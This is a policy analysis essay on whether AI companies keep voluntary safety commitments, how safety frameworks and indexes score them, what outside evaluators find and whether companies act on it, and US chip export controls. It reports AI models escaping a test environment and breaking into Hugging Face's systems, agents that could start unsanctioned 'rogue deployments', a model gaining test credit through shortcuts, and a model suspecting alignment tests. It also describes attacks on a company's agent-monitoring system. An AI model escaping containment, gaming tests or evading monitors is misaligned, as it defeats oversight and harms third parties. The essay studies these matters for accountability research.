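When AI companies made promises to the White House in 2023, their names were public, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept those promises. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, had an agency to enforce it but no list of the employers it covered.

### Eight promises and thirty indicators

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

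The commitments did not specify what a company had to do to fulfil them. In one, companies promised to protect children without saying how or from what. The researchers therefore divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect model weights (the numbers set during training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model) became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

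Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only documents the company had published by 31 December 2024. A company received 1 if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
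| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and each other | 4 | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*) | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
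| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The overall average was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13 percent).

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues report Palantir's score inconsistently. Their abstract gives an average of 17 percent, and their text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. But their table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23 percent. Protecting model weights is the lowest-scoring promise either way.

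The highest score is misleading. Eight of the companies received all four labelling points because they made no models that produce sound or images, and so had nothing to label. Leaving out those points lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent.

The scores also depend on judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 76 percent of them, and they would have agreed on about half by chance alone. They settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors and attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

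### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document that adequately showed the company had kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or may have kept it without publishing anything. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Salesforce, for instance, got no credit for its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. It might have earned the point by adding a sentence to say so, without changing what it did.

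Companies may also have good reasons not to disclose how they guard model weights, since a detailed account could help someone steal them. Still, each of the three points on weights went to at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

Other scores of zero may reflect promises that hardly applied to the company. Several signatories mostly do not develop models, yet they too promised to protect model weights. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so read literally, it did not commit a company to anything if the company never built such a model. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which avoided the question of which models the promises covered.

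A score of 1 can also mean little. All 16 companies got a point for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers knew this but chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps.

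### Why the scores do not measure an effect

Knowing everything the companies did by the end of 2024 would not be enough to tell what they would have done without the promises. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies also do this to advertise, so they might have done it anyway.

The scores do not establish whether signing the commitments changed companies' behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. These two comparisons largely overlap, because all six forum members were among the first seven signatories. Signing early may have made companies more careful, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices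 were already closer to the commitments. If so, much of the difference would have existed without the commitments.

A better study would have scored the companies just before they signed and again later, alongside similar companies that had not signed. If, for example, signatories' scores had risen from 30 to 53 percent and the others' from 20 to 40 percent, about 3 points of the signatories' 23-point rise could be attributed to the promises. Mistral and xAI did not sign in 2023 and might have served as a comparison, but both made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so the comparison would have lasted less than a year.

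Internal company documents could also help. A budget request that cited the White House commitments as the reason for a new security team would be nearly conclusive evidence that the commitments influenced the company. Anthropic publishes a page that matches each of its commitments to actions it has taken, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. Such a page makes promises easier to check, but it does not show which actions the company would have taken anyway.

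### What safety frameworks promise

After the Seoul summit, 12 companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to assess what these documents commit the companies to do. The criteria are drawn partly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

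In their ideal framework, a company makes an if-then promise. It first states how much risk it will accept, then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model shows that sign, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they cannot, the company stops development or deployment until they do. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through most steps of making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until its safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to get that help.

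The actual frameworks fell far short, with scores ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic and a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing, without making clear who would decide.

The low scores partly reflect the high standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require for AI. To see what might be feasible now, Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion, which gave a hypothetical company scoring 51 percent. Its lead over the median was widest on governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), at 75 percent against 20. The lead was narrowest on analysing risks, at 28 percent against 17,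 which suggests that the whole industry is weak there and companies have less to copy from each other.

Vague wording also makes a promise harder to test. If a company promises to pause under stated conditions, pausing when they arise is a hoop test for the claim that it keeps its word, since failing to pause would refute the claim but pausing would not prove it. A company that promises only to consider pausing can carry on without breaking its promise, so outsiders would need records of its discussions to know whether it considered a pause.

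### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on more than documents. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators, and seven experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

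Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the index's table, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage in the text still lists its grade as a C+. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and not every reviewer graded every area, so different reviewers could easily have given OpenAI a C+.

The index combines several kinds of evidence. Its grade for safety frameworks depends mainly on what companies have written. Its grade for information sharing depends mainly on disclosure, but also on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its grade for current harms comes closest to measuring conduct, because it covers how models perform in safety tests and how companies respond to serious incidents. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by publishing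 more, without changing how it builds models.

| Study | What it mainly measures | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosure: whether public documents show that a company did what it promised | It broke the promise, kept it privately, or had little to do |
| Stelling and colleagues | Words: how far a written framework matches good risk management | The framework is weak, though practice may be better or worse |
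| Future of Life Institute | A mixture of words, disclosure and conduct | Any of the above, or poor test results or a bad record |

Anthropic ranks first in both of the later studies, but the two results are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, however.

None of the three studies can fully test an if-then promise, because a company can have an excellent framework for years before anything triggers it. The most important evidence is what the company does when the condition is met and keeping the promise is against its interests.

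### When the condition is met

A company can avoid being tested on a promise by changing it first. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently.

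These changes are a reason to doubt the remaining promises. They are also weak evidence that the old promises mattered, since a company has less reason to rewrite a rule it expects to ignore. But the companies may have had other motives. For example, California's SB 53 lets the state fine a company for violating its own framework, so lawyers may now prefer vague promises to firm ones.

Two episodes from autumn 2026 show how hard it is to tell why a company acted.

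OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also reported several lasting changes, including running frontier training without live internet access and being able to halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

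Eleven days without frontier training is expensive, so the pause is stronger evidence of changed conduct than any document, though much weaker evidence that a promise caused the change. A containment failure triggered the pause, whereas an if-then promise of the kind Stelling and colleagues describe depends on a model's capabilities. Engineers might well stop a system that had got past its restrictions even if their company had promised nothing.

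OpenAI was also under pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, so OpenAI had reason to think the government might intervene if the company did not act itself.

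On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The article cannot have prompted the pause, which had begun nine days earlier, though executives may have known it was coming. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who might want reassurance too. Despite the pause, OpenAI announced a large set of new products that day.

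Suppose a company bound by its promises would have paused after such an incident with probability 0.8, and a company responding only to commercial and public pressure with probability 0.5. The pause then raises the probability that the promise mattered from 0.50 to only 0.62. These numbers are guesses, but the pause would be strong evidence only if a company responding to pressure alone were much less likely to pause.

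Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

Five days before Anthropic reported crossing its own danger threshold, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic may have reported the crossing simply to keep its promise to watch for it, but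 saying nothing after METR's assessment would have been awkward.

Where the statement appeared suggests another motive. Companies that sell shares have to warn investors about serious risks, and investors can sue over omissions. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The admission was also not clearly against Anthropic's interest. Ghana's health ministry gained little by crediting the campaign that had attacked its figures, but a company that tells investors its AI is about to accelerate its own research gives them a reason to buy the shares, even as it describes a danger.

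The statement is also only a disclosure. To count as a change in conduct, it would have to lead to a burdensome step, such as a new safeguard or a delayed release. Anthropic had released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before. The release did not necessarily break its policy, because under the rewritten version Anthropic would only consider a pause, and the decision depends partly on competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot use the absence of a pause to judge whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

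The companies hold most of the records that could separate these explanations. An evaluator with access would look for the following:

| Explanation | OpenAI's pause | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept a promise | A rule from before the incident that required a stop, and a record of staff applying it | A costly step that the policy required once the threshold was met |
| Commercial or legal caution | Warnings from lawyers, customers or investors before 20 September | Securities lawyers asking for the statement before safety staff had reached a conclusion |
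| Outside pressure | Contact with officials or journalists shortly before the pause | A decision made only after METR had shared its findings |
| A rewritten rule | Changes to the relevant rule between the first incidents and the pause | An earlier version of the policy that would have demanded more |

The explanations in more than one row could be true. A promise may work by giving journalists and investors something to hold a company to, in which case public pressure is part of how the promise works rather than a competing explanation. An evaluator should decide beforehand whether the theory of change assumes this. If it does, evidence that OpenAI feared bad publicity would partly support the theory, provided the publicity concerned a broken promise and not just the incident itself.

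Based on the public evidence, OpenAI changed its conduct for reasons that remain unclear, and Anthropic applied its threshold but has not shown that it gave anything up by doing so.

### The White House accord of 2026

OpenAI's pause was still in effect on 29 September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, signed a new set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

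Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to establish:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
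4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

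| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

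Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify what those companies do. The accord follows the first recommendation in part. Whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December is a much clearer question than whether it has protected children. But each company will write its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets a standard that is too low. A company that promises only to aim for a board meeting by 31 January can also keep its promise without holding one.

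The accord also suits its signatories better. All six train frontier models, while the 2023 signatories included business software makers that promised to protect model weights, although they mostly did not have any. The accord's coverage is narrower as a result, and it does not include Amazon or Microsoft, which both signed in 2023.

The accord looks weakest on public verification. Its auditors are an improvement on 2023, when nobody outside the companies had the job of checking. But they report to a committee of the company's board, and Stan notes that they have no deadline. If their findings stay private, researchers will again be scoring companies on what the companies choose to publish. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. In New York, that arrangement allowed employers to commission bias audits and then not post them.

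The promises remain voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later laws, but the accord could make them less likely if legislators conclude that the problem is already being dealt with.

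The December deadlines are for outputs, and missing them would be an implementation failure. If all six companies meet them, evaluators will still need to determine what the accord added. The Future of Life Institute's index provides a baseline because its evidence stops in June, almost four months before the signing. It found that Google DeepMind's framework had no internal or external audit mechanism, that xAI's had no audit or oversight body, and that Meta's gave the board no power over decisions to release models. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits, and both it and OpenAI made agreements with embedded outside assessors that autumn. A new auditor at Google or xAI would therefore be stronger evidence that the accord had an effect than one at Anthropic.

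Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, offer a rough comparison. If they appoint auditors and board committees as quickly as the signatories, the accord probably deserves little credit, and new laws in Europe and several American states may be a better explanation. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but most of the 2023 commitments lacked even this comparison.

An auditor changes a company's conduct only if the company does something costly because of what the auditor found. The best evidence of this would be a dated finding that a control had failed, followed by a repair, a delayed release or a halted training run that the company had not already planned. The number of incidents that companies disclose would be much less useful. The task force has told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so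 the number could rise because companies have become more honest or because their models have become harder to control.

The companies could make the test easier by agreeing now to publish, by the end of 2027, how many failed controls their auditors found, how many of those the companies fixed, and which releases they delayed as a result. If the auditors found serious failures and no company delayed or changed anything, the theory behind the accord would have failed. If the auditors found no failures, someone should test them by deliberately disabling a control and seeing whether they notice.

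## Outside testing of AI models and what companies did with the findings

Independent organisations were testing frontier models before companies made any promises to the White House. METR published its first evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in March 2023. Such tests have now been running for more than three years, long enough for researchers to check whether companies act on the findings.

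### From access to a verified fix

Outside testing is supposed to make AI safer in five steps:

1. An outside body gets access to a model, or to the systems a company uses to control it.
2. The testers find a danger.
3. The company responds, for example by changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.
4. Someone checks that the fix works.
5. The risk of harm falls.

UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, points out that independent evaluators can also verify what companies claim about their models, and a government could use that information even if the company did nothing in response.

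The numbers of tests and findings don't measure what companies did with the findings. Even the number of tests is easy to misread. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models. The companies did 68 percent of these evaluations themselves. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, and some of them receive funding from the developers they help to evaluate.

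Outside testers may also have little say over how their findings are judged and presented. The Future of Life Institute reported in November 2025 that, after outsiders tested a Google DeepMind model, the company's own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

### 179 serious findings, 25 documented responses

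In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined the third step. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

They classed 211 of these findings as *adverse*, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Using the companies' standards makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant, although the researchers still had to judge which hazards qualified.

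They also set criteria in advance for significant risk, which 179 findings met. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent.

Policymakers did little more than the companies. The researchers documented some policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

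Casper is not a neutral observer, since he has long argued for stronger outside oversight. But the study uses public documents, so anyone who disputes a classification can check it.

### Why a missing response is hard to interpret

A finding counts as answered only if the company fixed the problem, said so in public and credited the testers. The study would have produced the same figures if companies had fixed 14 percent of the 179 problems and publicly credited the testers every time, or if they had fixed half and credited the testers for only 28 percent of those fixes. As with null compliance under New York's hiring law, outsiders can't distinguish between two very different situations, here a problem that was never fixed and one that was fixed without public credit.

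Companies have reasons other than security to keep quiet about what outside testers found. A company that credits an outsider admits that its own staff missed something. A single update may also fix dozens of problems, and the company may not bother to list who reported each one.

Some findings may not have needed a fix. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a METR test of GPT-5.4 that first suggested the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had passed some of the tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. METR caught this itself, but other testers may not be as careful. Other companies may have had too little time to fix the problems, since a finding published in August 2026 was less than four months old when the study came out.

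The 25 documented responses could also overstate the effect of testing. A company that was already planning a safeguard when a tester reported the problem can truthfully mention the tester in its announcement, even though the report changed nothing. The share of findings that caused a fix could be much higher than 14 percent, but for this reason it could also be lower.

Outside testing may also prevent problems that testers never report, because a company that expects testers may look harder for flaws before the testing starts. The study cannot detect this. One of the few ways to check would be to compare companies' private test records from before and after they first invited outside testers.

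Still, some responses are well documented. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day of learning about them. The short gap is strong evidence that CAISI's findings prompted the fixes, because it is very unlikely that OpenAI was about to fix the same two flaws that day anyway.

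Most company statements about the effects of outside testing are vaguer. For example, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessments have shaped the company's deployment decisions. This may well be true, but an evaluator cannot check it without knowing which finding changed which decision.

### Records and repeat tests

The company's dated internal records and a repeat of the original test would distinguish between most of these possibilities.

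| What happened | What the company's records would contain | What a repeat test would find |
|---|---|---|
| The finding led to a fix | Work that began after the report arrived and refers to it | The problem has gone |
| The company was going to fix it anyway | A plan or unfinished fix from before the report | The problem has gone |
| The finding was wrong | Failed attempts to reproduce it | No sign of the problem |
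| The company did nothing | No fix, or a decision not to make one | The problem is still there |

Repeating a test can show whether a problem remains, but finding out why it went away requires the records. The repeat also has to be at least as demanding as the original. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which performance improved by up to 59 percent when the model could process 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million. If the second test used the lower limit, the danger might seem to have gone only because the testers stopped too soon. Testers should also try variations of the original attack, since a company can block that exact attack and leave similar ones open.

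If the companies opened their records on a random 50 of the 154 cases to a trusted outsider, the outsider could estimate the share of all cases with an undisclosed fix. The estimate would be within about 11 percentage points of the true share 19 times out of 20. A result of 60 percent would mean that the main problem was secrecy, while 5 percent would mean that the companies mostly ignored the testers.

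Testers could run an experiment with minor flaws by reporting a random half immediately and the rest a month later. If companies fixed the first half sooner, the reports must have caused the difference. Delaying the report of a dangerous flaw would be irresponsible.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models remotely and shortly before release, which misses dangers that arise earlier in development. In one incident, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier.

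METR had already begun to look at how companies use AI internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not yet make such a deployment very hard to shut down.

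The companies could not veto the report, but they could remove confidential details, and any of them could withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. METR carried out a second round of risk assessments between August and October 2026.

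Testers who work on site can produce findings quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. That visit was less satisfactory because they could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much to read that they relied on AI agents that often made mistakes.

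Anthropic made a longer arrangement in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

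In September, Sam Altman had promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a narrower arrangement in which four assessors each have a set task. The table draws on terms published in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the longer extracts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

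| Assessor | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | To publish what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce | For six weeks, it checks how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
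| METR | It looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | It studies what happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says its access is not like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it much harder to learn what happened to a finding, because the staff who reported it are the most likely to know if managers ignored it. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for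 this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The assessors won the right to describe the limits of their assessments. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

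The evaluators' independence is also in question. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments. But Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members share staff, board members and charitable funders and have close ties to industry. One METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared funders do not show that any finding is wrong, but they make agreement between two of these organisations weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones.

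A deeper problem is that companies can end these arrangements, so evaluators who need to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. METR more or less acknowledged this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also warns that working inside companies on their terms could make those terms seem normal.

The new arrangements could nevertheless supply much of the missing evidence. METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to see whether a finding led to a change, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. If Transluce repeats the tests behind its first report, it can report which problems OpenAI has fixed. However, the terms Transluce has listed do not require OpenAI to publish a response. A proposal by Charnock and colleagues would close this gap by having evaluators report in detail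 at least every quarter, including on recommendations the company has not addressed. The company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report its progress, and evaluators would keep testing whether the fixes still worked.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for flaws that attackers could use. But the published report may then describe a model that no longer has the problem, so it should give the dates when testers reported each problem and when it was fixed.

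### Good tests and formal audits

When companies describe good outside testing, they mostly discuss whether the results are valid. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry association, says outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly which claim they are testing, describe the tools and amount of computing power they gave the model, and check for anything that could distort the score.

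One such distortion occurs when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that scoring too well might lead its developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52 percent of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, so it might have behaved differently without that suspicion.

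This is good advice, and a company should not have to change a model because of a bad test. But OpenAI's list of what evaluation standards should require covers nothing after the test, such as having the company say what it did next.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information, verify the company's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. They would look at the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, and their conclusions would expire when the systems changed.

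The proposal grades audits by how much they can establish. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors spend a limited time on specific systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors use more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at levels 3 and 4.

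The best argument for this is that outsiders cannot check the third and fourth steps of the chain from public documents, and companies will never publish everything. An auditor could confirm that a fix exists without revealing how it works. But audits cost money, there are few qualified auditors, and an audit is only as useful as the standard it applies. Several people who co-wrote the proposal work for organisations that could become auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, for instance by giving them a certificate to point to after an accident. An Illinois law, SB 315, will test part of the idea by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

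### Whether to expand testing now

The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Whether more testing is a good use of money depends heavily on what share of serious problems companies fix, which the Belfer study could not measure. If companies fix only 14 of every 100, testers who find another 100 will bring about at most 14 more fixes. Raising the share to 28 percent would achieve as much without any new tests. If companies are quietly fixing 80 of every 100, finding more problems is far more useful.

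Some expansion of outside testing is justified before its outcomes are known. One person found several unknown flaws at Anthropic in three weeks, and the team at OpenAI could not keep up with the evidence, so more evaluators with inside access would probably find more. Funding repeat tests and a public register of serious findings, with the date and nature of each company's response, would also make sense. These would cost little compared with training a frontier model and would show whether a bigger expansion was worthwhile. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect some risks, which is a fair argument for cheap steps like these.

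The 449 reports would not justify a large permanent budget, and neither would more findings or more evaluators embedded at AI companies, because all three numbers could grow without companies changing anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

A funder could therefore pay for two years of wider testing on condition that someone repeats the test behind each serious finding within six months of the finding being reported. If most of the problems were gone and company records linked the fixes to the findings, the funder would have a good case for expanding testing further. If more than half of the problems remained, further funding should go towards giving someone the power to require fixes.

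## United States controls on AI chip exports to China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia cannot legally ship its best chips there without a licence. These controls are legally binding, unlike outside testing, which AI companies can refuse. They are also in some ways easier to evaluate than a company's promise, because chips leave shipping records and need large buildings and a lot of electricity. But after four years Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, and analysts who accept this disagree about whether the controls have failed.

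### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules. They restricted exports to China of high-performance computing chips, other advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the rules also cover some chips made abroad if their production involves certain American technology. CNAS (2023), another think tank, pointed out that the controls depended on the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, US allies whose companies make essential chipmaking tools.

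| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts the most powerful chips and the tools for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the rules to many more chips and tools | Tighter |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Major updates, including the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The government blocks sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits | Tighter |
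| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government says it will allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

According to a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), the 2022 rules let Nvidia and others keep selling China slightly slower chips, which BIS said offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The restrictions on legal sales therefore had little force in their first year, and they weakened again once the government agreed to license the H200. Because the rules changed so much, a claim that four years of controls have or have not worked covers several different policies.

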